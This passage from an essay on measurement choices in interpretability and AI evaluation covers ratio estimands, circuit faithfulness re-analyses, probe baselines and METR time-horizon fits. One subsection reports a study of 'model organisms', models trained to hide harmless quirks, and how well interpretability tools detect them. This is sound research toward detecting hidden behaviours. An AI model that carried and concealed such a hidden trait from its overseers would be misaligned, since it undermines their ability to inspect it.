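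Whether overshooting is good or bad depends on the question. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, argues that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so it splits the measure in two. One metric rewards high performance, so a ratio above 1 improves the score. The other measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so a ratio above 1 worsens the score.

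Weighting can also make the problem worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, weights each score by its own absolute value so that near-zero scores don't dilute strong effects. Applied to the logit gaps recovered here, this method would give D 83% of the weight and produce a result of 8.4. The method is reasonable if large scores reflect strong effects, but here the largest score comes from a small denominator.

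### The question behind each average

The ratio of means gives the share of the total effect, so it is the right estimand if a researcher wants to know how much of a behaviour, summed over all prompts, depends on a component. Health economists need the same kind of ratio when they compare a treatment's extra cost with the extra health it produces. Kakehi (2026), in *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, defines this estimand as the average effect on cost divided by the average effect on health, and explicitly assumes that the denominator is not close to zero. The average of each patient's own cost per year of healthy life is of little use to a health service that pays for everyone's treatment, especially if some patients gain almost nothing.

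The ratio of means also matches how current algorithms search for circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that these algorithms score each connection by summing its effects over all the samples, so a ratio of sums better tests what they were searching for. The paper attributes the very poor faithfulness of samples with small denominators to the metric, not to major defects in the circuit.

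The mean of ratios gives the expected share for a randomly chosen prompt. It is the right estimand if every prompt should count equally and a share makes sense for each one. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a component's share is similar on easy and hard prompts. The denominators then need to be well away from zero. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages the recovery over individual examples, with a mean denominator of 10 to 13 logits. A mean that large is much safer than 0.1, although it doesn't rule out a few small denominators.

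The median gives the share for a typical prompt. It is the right estimand if the question is what usually happens and the size of the exceptions doesn't matter. Ignoring their size is a disadvantage if the exceptions are common. For example, if a patch recovers 80% of the gap on 51 prompts and nothing on the other 49, the median is still 80%.

The same choice arises in other fields. For websites, *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) compares total clicks divided by total visits with the average of each user's click rate. It cites a report from the search company Yandex that a change to a site can raise one measure and lower the other.

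When medical researchers randomise whole groups, such as hospitals or schools, instead of individuals, they have to decide whether to give equal weight to every participant or to every group. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023) explain in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* that the two weightings answer different questions. Researchers must also choose between comparing overall summaries and averaging the comparisons within each group. These choices can produce different estimands when the result is a ratio. In a re-analysis of one published trial, Kahan and colleagues got odds ratios from 1.38 (p = .17) to 1.83 (p = .03) for the same patients, so whether the result was conventionally significant depended on the estimand.

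### Saturation and the choice of baseline

The readout matters even without prompt D. On prompt A, the patch raises the logit difference from 0 to 3, which is 75% of the way to the clean value of 4. It also raises the two-way probability from 50% to 95%, which is 94% of the way to the clean value of 98%. The percentages differ because the probability curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so raising the logit difference from 3 to 4 adds only 3 percentage points.

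Using probabilities can also make a patch look worse. The patch in the earlier example raised the logit difference from −6 to −2. If the clean logit difference is 2, that patch recovers half of the gap in logits but only 13% of the gap in probability.

Components of a language model contribute to the logits roughly by addition, so the logit difference is usually the better readout for measuring one component's contribution. The probability is better for measuring how often the model would choose the correct token. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* measures recovery in logits, because probabilities gave an unstable score, but uses a probability-based measure of how strongly the model suppresses the correct answer at its output. *Temporal Preference Concepts* adds a third readout, the logarithm of the answer's probability. With two-way probabilities, the ratio of means for the gap recovered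 would be 0.96 on the log probability, higher than on the logit difference or the probability.

The formula determines what a score of 0 means. A patch that does nothing leaves the patched run identical to the corrupted run, so its gap recovered is 0 on both readouts. Its patched/clean ratio of means, however, is −0.33 for logit differences and 0.42 for probabilities. The 0.94 in the table is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a patch that does nothing would have scored 0.42. Rescaling it so that such a patch scores 0 gives (0.94 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or 0.90, which is the gap recovered.

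The gap-recovered formula is the natural choice for measuring the effect of a patch, because the corrupted run shows what happens without it. Patched/clean can be the right formula for how much of the model's preference a circuit reproduces by itself, as long as the readout is the logit difference, which is 0 when the model has no preference between the two tokens. The two-way probability is 50% in that case, so a ratio of probabilities would not be 0 for a circuit that reproduces none of the preference.

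Changing a baseline can alter every score without changing a ranking. In *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) score route-planning software by comparing its solutions with the best ones known. When they updated 54 of the 212 reference solutions, the scores changed and none were negative any more, but the programs kept the same order. However, ignoring solutions worse than a fixed threshold reversed one ranking. A claim only that one component matters more than another may therefore be less sensitive to the baseline than a percentage.

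### Noise or a different estimand

More data would make the difference between 0.74 and 3.00 clearer, though with only four prompts the researcher might dismiss it as noise. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the mean of ratios runs from −4.4 to 10.4, which includes 0.74. If she collected 400 prompts, with a hundred behaving like each of A, B, C and D, the two results would still be 0.74 and 3.00, but the intervals would shrink to 0.72–0.77 for the ratio of means and 2.6–3.4 for the mean of ratios.

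A persistent gap can mean that the variants have different estimands or that one of the estimators is biased. To tell which, the researcher has to write down what each variant would equal if she had every prompt in the population. If those quantities differ, the variants have different estimands.

Excluding D also changes the estimand, because the result then describes only prompts on which the model clearly prefers the correct answer, which may well be the population she cares about. The rule requires only the clean runs, so she can choose the threshold and apply it before she sees any patched result.

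The quantity that the mean of ratios is supposed to estimate may also not exist. In the example, D's gap is always 0.1, but real gaps vary, and some may fall arbitrarily close to zero. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) note in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* that if the numerator and denominator are normally distributed, the expected value of their ratio doesn't exist. A few prompts with tiny gaps can then dominate the average in a sample of any size. The ratio of the two expected values still exists if the expected denominator isn't zero.

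Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, simulated what happens when researchers average individual ratios and calculate an ordinary confidence interval. With 500 pairs of measurements instead of 20, the intervals were accurate in fewer situations because they were narrower but still centered around the wrong value. Removing extreme ratios reduced the variability but not the bias. Franz took the ratio of means as the true value, so some of what he calls bias is a change of estimand, but it is still an error for researchers who average individual ratios and believe they are estimating the ratio of means.

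### Confidence intervals for a ratio

Even for the ratio of means, the usual confidence interval can be unreliable. It comes from the delta method, which treats the ratio as linear for small changes in the numerator and denominator. This works well if the mean denominator is many standard errors from zero, but it fails near zero, where a small error in the denominator can make the ratio enormous or reverse its sign.

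Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, tested the delta method on simulated data. The numerator had a mean of 1, the denominator had a mean between 0.01 and 0.75, and both had a standard deviation of 1. With a mean denominator of 0.01, the 95% intervals came close to containing the true ratio 95% of the time only when the sample exceeded 300,000 observations. At that size, the mean denominator is about 5.5 standard errors from zero. Franz's rule of thumb is less strict and allows the delta method when the mean denominator is more than 3 standard errors from zero.

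Fieller's method, which the statistician E. C. Fieller developed from the 1930s onwards, avoids estimating the distribution of the ratio. It instead tests every possible value of the ratio and keeps those that the data don't reject. If the true ratio is $\rho$, then $\bar{y} - \rho\bar{x}$ should be close to zero. The 95% confidence set contains every $\rho$ for which

$$\frac{|\bar{y} - \rho\bar{x}|}{\sqrt{s_{\bar{y}}^2 - 2\rho\, s_{\bar{x}\bar{y}} + \rho^2 s_{\bar{x}}^2}} \leq t$$

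where $s_{\bar{x}}$ and $s_{\bar{y}}$ are the standard errors of the two means, $s_{\bar{x}\bar{y}}$ is their covariance and $t$ is the usual critical value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents the same idea for two independent groups.

For the logit gap recovered on all four prompts, the delta method gives an interval from 0.34 to 1.15. The mean denominator is 3.025 with a standard error of 0.975, so it is 3.10 standard errors from zero. This satisfies Franz's rule, but the critical value for four observations is 3.18, so the denominator is not significantly different from zero. Fieller's set is therefore unbounded and contains every ratio above 0.49 and every ratio below −11.8.

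Von Luxburg and Franz explain this shape with a graph that has the mean denominator on the horizontal axis and the mean numerator on the vertical axis. An ellipse around the point given by the two means represents the uncertainty. The possible ratios are the slopes of the lines from the origin that touch or cross the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, some of these lines are almost vertical, with very large positive slopes on one side of the axis and very large negative slopes on the other. If the ellipse contains the origin, every slope is possible, so the data don't rule out any ratio.

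An unlimited confidence set is a correct result when the data contain too little information about the denominator. Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In one real data set he re-analysed, the denominator was only just significant, and Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods gave upper limits below 10. He also warns against reporting a ratio only when Fieller's limits are finite, because intervals selected this way no longer have guaranteed 95% coverage.

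Fieller's method applies only to the ratio of means. It assumes that the two means are approximately normally distributed, which is doubtful with four prompts. For skewed data, Franz recommends a version that resamples the test statistic above instead of the ratio. With the 400 prompts, the mean denominator is about 36 standard errors from zero, and Fieller's method gives the interval of 0.72–0.77 reported earlier.

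The researcher wanted to know how much of the total effect the patch restores. She could have selected the 0.74 in advance, and ruled out the other twenty-three results as answers to that question, by writing one sentence before she ran the model:

> The estimand is the mean increase in logit difference from the corrupted run to the patched run, divided by the mean increase from the corrupted run to the clean run. Both means include every prompt of this type.

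## Re-measurement experiments on circuits and probes in language models

The ratios in the worked calculation varied so much partly because one invented prompt had a tiny denominator. Researchers can test whether real results are as sensitive by keeping the model and the claim fixed and changing only the measurement. Several teams have done this for circuits, probes and related tools.

### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

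In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-measured three published circuits in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer usually contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Miller and colleagues found that six choices define the ablation that researchers use to test a circuit. The table lists these choices and shows what Kevin Wang and colleagues chose in 2023 when they tested the GPT-2 circuit discussed below.

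| Choice | Options | Test of the GPT-2 circuit |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features | Heads |
| Which kind of component to replace | A node (a component's whole output), an edge (the connection from one component to a later one) or a branch (a path from input to output) | Nodes |
| What to replace it with | Zero, a noisy version, a mean over many prompts, or the activation from one other prompt (resampling) | Mean |
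| Which token positions to treat as part of the circuit | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies | Only those specified |
| Direction | Destroy information in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
| Which set to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same choices. For example, the paper that introduced the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC and the one that introduced a circuit for comparing years differed only in that one ablated single edges and the other ablated whole paths. Researchers also used different metrics, such as the share of correct answers or the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

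### The circuit with a score of 87%

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for it and tested the circuit by replacing the attention heads outside it with their mean activations. They took those means over prompts that used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names. The isolated circuit's mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 87% of the full model's.

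Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. This method leaves every connection between two heads in the circuit intact, including connections that the circuit is supposed to exclude. Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead and got substantially higher scores. When they also kept to the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. They considered this result troubling because this variant matched the original hypothesis best.

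Ablating with resampled activations gave lower scores than ablating with mean activations. The difference was significant for node ablation (p = 0.00001) but not for edge ablation. Ignoring the specified token positions also lowered the scores. Across all the combinations, some scores were above 100% and others were below 0%, where a negative score means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

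The number of prompts used to calculate the mean activations also affected the score. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. A mean over a few prompts still partly reflects the particular names in them, which may push the model towards a wrong answer. This is a problem with the estimator rather than the estimand. Researchers who want to know the effect of replacing an activation with its true average should use as many prompts as they can.

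By contrast, the order of averaging and dividing changes the estimand, as in the worked calculation. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave a substantially higher score than dividing one mean by the other. The score also depends on the mix of prompts, as it does in benchmarks. Half of the wording patterns introduce the two names in one order and half in the other, and one order consistently scored higher.

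Scores also varied widely between prompts under any one method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that a good circuit's scores should vary little across prompts, since otherwise very high scores may cancel out very low ones in the average.

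Miller and colleagues found similar problems with the other two circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. Its discoverers had specified token positions but ignored them when testing it. Restricting the circuit to those positions lowered its score a lot, which suggests that the model does important computation at other positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did much better if they replaced the activations with mean values than with resampled ones.

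The third circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With resampled activations, the isolated circuit was right 0% of the time, compared with the one in three expected from guessing. Each replacement activation came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so it removed the right answer and supplied a wrong one. Ablating the whole model with means gave about 33%. The 0% doesn't refute the original claim, because that study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

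### A correct circuit that depends on the ablation

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it's hard to say which of these scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because they knew the program, they also knew what every connection did.

One of their compiled models reads a string of characters and reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries a single piece of useful information, which is the position of each token. Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

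- If researchers replace its activation with zero, the head no longer knows the positions and the calculation fails, so the edge belongs to the circuit.
- If they replace it with the activation from another input, the positions stay the same and the calculation still works, so the edge doesn't belong to the circuit.

This mismatch had affected an earlier test of three circuit-finding algorithms. The team defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, and none of them fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes and defined the correct circuit by resampling. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly, on this model and on another that reverses a sequence.

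Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the names example, a circuit found with zero ablation must include the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next. With mean ablation, the circuit only needs the mechanism for picking the right name, because the mean activations already carry the information that a name comes next. This depends on which prompts researchers average over. If they used ordinary web text, the mean would no longer carry that information, so the result would probably be closer to that of zero ablation.

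Zhang and Nanda had already compared some of these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They varied the metric (logit difference or probability), the method of corruption (random noise or a different prompt) and the number of layers patched at once. Noise can push activations far outside the model's normal range, so the resulting damage may come from the unusual activations rather than the loss of particular information. Using probability as the metric can hide components that work against the correct answer, because a probability already close to zero can barely fall further.

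Zhang and Nanda recommended particular practices. Miller and colleagues examined more choices and, for many of them, didn't think there was one correct option. But they insisted that the test should match the claim, so researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges at certain token positions should ablate edges at those positions.

### How stable is the circuit itself?

These experiments scored circuits that someone had already found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) asked in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* whether an algorithm would find the same circuit again. They studied EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients (how quickly the output changes as an activation changes) instead of patching edges one by one. It averages these gradients over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs, then keeps the edges with the largest estimated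 effects.

The experiments used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The three tasks were identifying the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year that must be later than another. The researchers varied the input data by bootstrapping (drawing a new sample of the same size from the original prompts, with repeats allowed), generating new data sets, and paraphrasing the prompts.

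To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

They also measured the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

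| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| Freshly generated data sets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 edges if their Jaccard index is 0.561, and about 88 if it is 0.790. Méloux and colleagues emphasise the bootstrap result as evidence that the method is very sensitive to its sample. But bootstrapping is supposed to imitate the variation between fresh samples, so the first two rows should be similar. They may differ because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, or because the fresh prompts came from a different source. For a team planning to replicate a circuit with new prompts, 0.790 is probably more relevant.

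Averaging also obscures differences between models. Circuits in GPT-2 were more stable and more accurate than those in the Llama models. But the overlaps in GPT-2 formed several clusters, which suggests that the method can find a few distinct circuits for the same task.

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and tried seven combinations of scoring method, aggregation and intervention on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the indirect-object task, they got two very different circuits by changing only the aggregation, from the sum of an edge's scores to their median. The circuits had seven and six edges and shared only two (Jaccard index 0.182). Both had an error of 69%, so error gave no basis for choosing between them.

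These circuits disagreed with the full model on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable. The year task is a better test, because six of the seven settings had errors of 19% or 20%. Their circuits still differed, and the Jaccard index with a central reference circuit was as low as 0.086. This is partly due to size, since a circuit of 10 edges can't have a high index with one of 28. In one comparison with an index of 0.571, all 16 edges of the smaller circuit were also in the larger one.

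The indirect-object results also include a case that resembles the findings of Miller and colleagues. Two of the seven settings produced the same six edges, but the error was 69% in one and 82% in the other. This is probably because one setting filled the rest of the network with activations from corrupted prompts and the other used mean activations for each token position.

Stability alone doesn't show that a circuit is correct. When Méloux and colleagues added strong noise to GPT-2's inputs as the intervention, the resulting circuits became more alike but matched the model's behaviour poorly.

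### Floors and ceilings for probes

Probes involve a similar choice of baseline. Researchers often report a probe's accuracy or its $R^2$, the share of the variation in some quantity that it predicts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that neither number means much by itself, because a simple look at the input might predict the same quantity. He proposes to compare each score with a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The normalised score is

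$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

This has the same form as the gap-recovered formula for activation patching. The floor corresponds to the corrupted run and the ceiling to the clean run.

Garg first tested the idea on small transformers that he had trained to combine the results of several studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. A probe for the total weight had an $R^2$ of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data where random error dominated. The $R^2$ fell because the new data contained less information for the model to represent, not because the model's internal representation had deteriorated. The exact ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score was 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.82 on the new data.

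He then applied the method to four well-known claims about what language models and similar networks represent. The table shows some of the results, with $R^2$ in the New York row and accuracy in the others.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 (two model sizes) |
| Othello board, as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
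| Othello board, as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Attributes of a chatbot's user, such as age | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

For New York, the floor used only short sequences of letters and numbers in the place names. The published scores are no better than this floor, so they can't show that the model has a map of the city. For places worldwide and in the United States, however, the probes recovered 63–77% of the gap between floor and ceiling, which supports the broader claim about geography.

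Othello is a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. The baseline records who placed each disc but ignores the flips. A linear probe trained to label discs as black or white did worse than this baseline, while one trained to label them as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs") scored 0.99. A researcher's conclusion about whether a linear probe can recover the board state could therefore depend on how she labelled the squares.

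How far the truth probes beat the floor also depends on the test set. On statements comparing two numbers, the floor was 0.97–0.99, because the wording was enough to predict the answer. When researchers trained a probe on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, the wording no longer helped, so the floor fell to chance, but the probe still reached 0.97.

Garg doesn't interpret a high floor as evidence that the model lacks a representation. The conversations used for the user-attribute probes were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so a text classifier could identify it almost perfectly. A probe that does equally well on these conversations doesn't show whether the model represents the attribute.

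His method also adds choices. A richer description of the input raises the floor and lowers the normalised score, so a researcher could choose the floor that favours her claim. He couldn't estimate the ceiling for the probes of language models, so he set it to 1, which makes their normalised scores approximate. The formula also has the small-denominator problem when the floor is close to the ceiling. With a floor of 0.98 and a ceiling of 1, a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy changes the normalised score by 50 points. In such cases, he compares the raw score directly with the floor.

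### Pooling over tokens and layers

A model produces a separate set of activations for every token and layer, so researchers who want one result per sentence have to pool them. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared three ways to pool them. The study uses sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model then writes a short label for each feature, such as "musical instruments".

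Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian and measured how much the sets of active features overlapped between versions of the same sentence. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the script can change while the words stay the same. With features read at the last token, the mean Jaccard index was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 for a paraphrase and 0.50 for a change of language. It was 0.39 when all three changed and only the meaning stayed the same, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

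This order was the same when Karne used the mean over all tokens, although the effect sizes changed. With the maximum over tokens, nearly every overlap was close to 1, so the comparison couldn't distinguish the conditions. Karne used the last token throughout the paper because only that rule clearly separated the overlaps from their baselines.

That choice was based on the results. Rejecting the maximum is easy to justify, since a measure that gives almost everything the same score is useless here. The mean is a more serious alternative. It gave the same order, so the claim that script matters less than language doesn't depend on choosing the last token, though the particular values, such as 0.73, depend on it.

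The pooling comparison covers only these overlaps, not the paper's main finding about labels. For the main finding, Karne selected features that were active for both the English original and a Russian paraphrase and had a label describing some content. In the deepest layer tested, these features were inactive for 7.3% of English paraphrases but 30.1% of the Serbian versions. The rate of inactivity was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin script. Labels from a different language model gave almost the same ratio, 1.36.

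However, "inactive" here means inactive at the last token, so a feature for musical instruments could respond to the Serbian word for "violin" in the middle of a sentence and still count as a miss. Some misses also may not contradict the label. When Karne checked 60 misses by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. The miss rate therefore measures whether a feature behaves the same way across languages at the end of a sentence, which isn't quite the same as whether its label is accurate.

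### Different training, same behaviour

Researchers often test interpretability tools on "model organisms", models they have trained to have a hidden quirk. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked whether the results depend on how the quirk was trained into the model. Unlike the other experiments in this section, theirs mainly varied the model and kept the measurement fixed.

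They built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they applied four tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

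Scores varied widely between training methods, even though the models behaved similarly. Quirks were often hardest to detect when the team had put them in the model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were also hard to detect in "student" models, which learned a quirk by imitating another model's outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of trained models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the team checked this for only one quirk.

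Researchers who claim that a tool "detects hidden quirks" therefore need to specify which models the claim covers, just as they need to specify the prompts for a faithfulness score. The ranking of training methods also changed across quirks, tools and the two base models.

One part of the study held the models fixed and changed the measurement. An activation oracle can read a model's activations directly, or it can read the difference between those activations and the original model's. For the models that preferred Italian food, scores varied greatly between training methods when the oracles read the differences, but were roughly the same for every method when the oracles read the activations directly. A researcher who used only the direct readings might have concluded that the training method hardly mattered.

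Szablewski and colleagues also reported the highest score from two or three layers, which inflates the scores somewhat. They applied the same rule to every model, so this affects the level of the scores more than the comparison between training methods.

### Unreliable metrics or different questions?

These results could mean that the metrics are unreliable, or that each metric reliably measures a different quantity. The Tracr experiment is the best evidence for the second explanation. Three algorithms that had seemed to fail scored perfectly once the definition of the correct circuit matched the ablation they used. The same explanation fits mean and zero ablation, the two ways of labelling an Othello board, and probe scores with and without a floor, because the variants in each pair have different estimands.

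It doesn't fit every case. Wang and colleagues presumably didn't mean to ask what happens when the mean activation comes from seven prompts per template, and few researchers want to know which circuit a method finds in one particular sample of prompts. In these cases the variation comes from the estimator and is unreliability in the ordinary sense. The choice between summing an edge's scores and taking their median could be a difference in estimand or in estimator. The two rules define importance differently, but researchers seldom have a particular definition in mind when they choose one.

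For the three circuits, different estimands probably explain most of the larger changes in the scores. That is a weak defence of a published score if the paper never specified its estimand, because one can be found afterwards to fit almost any number. A reader who sees "87% faithful" will probably assume that the circuit does most of the model's computation on most prompts, which is a stronger claim than the score supports.

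These experiments show the range of results that was available, but not which variants the original researchers tried or why they chose the one they published. They therefore don't show how often researchers choose a variant because it makes their result look better. For the GPT-2 circuit, even the direction of any bias is unclear. Several alternatives would have given Wang and colleagues a score higher than 87%, but a perfect circuit scores 100%, so a score well above 100% would have looked worse. They may never have calculated the alternatives.

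We also can't estimate from these experiments what share of published findings would change under re-measurement, because Miller and colleagues examined three circuits, Garg examined four influential claims about probes, and neither drew a random sample of the literature. To find out how often researchers pick the favourable variant, someone would have to compare published analyses with plans or logs that the researchers made before they saw the results.

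## Re-analyses of published capability evaluations

Scores for whole models also depend on measurement choices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, tests AI models and reports how long a task each one can complete. Its chart of these "time horizons" is among the best-known pictures of AI progress. METR has published many alternatives to its own measurement choices, and in 2026 it showed how much the chart's values can change.

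### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. The 2026 version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the skilled people who completed it, or estimates a time if nobody did. The model then attempts the task, typically eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

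METR fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fit chooses $h$ and the slope $\beta$. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. For a chance of 80%, $\beta\log(h/t)$ has to equal $\log 4$, which gives

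$$\text{80% horizon} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $h$ at 12 hours, a slope of 1 gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours, and a slope of 0.6 gives 71 minutes. Because two parameters describe the whole curve, the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, pointed out that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, since those successes make the curve shallower.

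A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore describes performance on a task drawn at random from METR's suite, and a different suite could produce a different horizon for the same model.

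### One mistake and eleven other curves

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much the horizons depended on the analysis, starting with a mistake in its own software. Until that month, the software had subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$ when fitting each curve, which made the curves too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and a shallow curve can fit those successes only if its midpoint is further to the right, so the penalty raised the 50% horizon. Removing it lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less. METR was trying to estimate the same quantity before and after the correction, so this was an error in the estimator.

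The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It had the longest 50% horizon of any model at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. Even without the penalty, the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which models occasionally fail. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 where it predicted 50%. A shallower curve reduces these large losses, so fitting flattens the curve and moves the midpoint to the right again.

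To show the effect, the note's author altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The author then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One gave all models the same slope, another assumed that no model succeeds more than 99.5% of the time, and several, such as a rolling average of the success rate, assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models generally changed less.

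These curves all have the same estimand, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt the estimate. To choose between them, the author left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks, and checked its predictions for the missing ones. The logistic curve with a common slope predicted best, but METR's standard curve and several others came close.

### Which tasks, and how long they take

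About 15% of the suite's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Excluding these tasks changes most 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that reduction comes from excluding the five tasks of RE-Bench, a public set of research-engineering problems. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never did.

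Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems. The author concluded that the high scores were probably genuine and that the drop showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. But using only private tasks would have been a reasonable rule to set in advance, and a reader who saw only that result would have thought Opus 4.6 much less exceptional.

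The human times are uncertain too. The author estimated that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times probably include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This matters most for recent models. METR reported when it introduced the suite in January 2026 that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had completed them.

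To estimate the effect, the author added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The values marked "about" were calculated from percentages in the note.

| Analysis for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
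| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the data. The author couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% for leading models.

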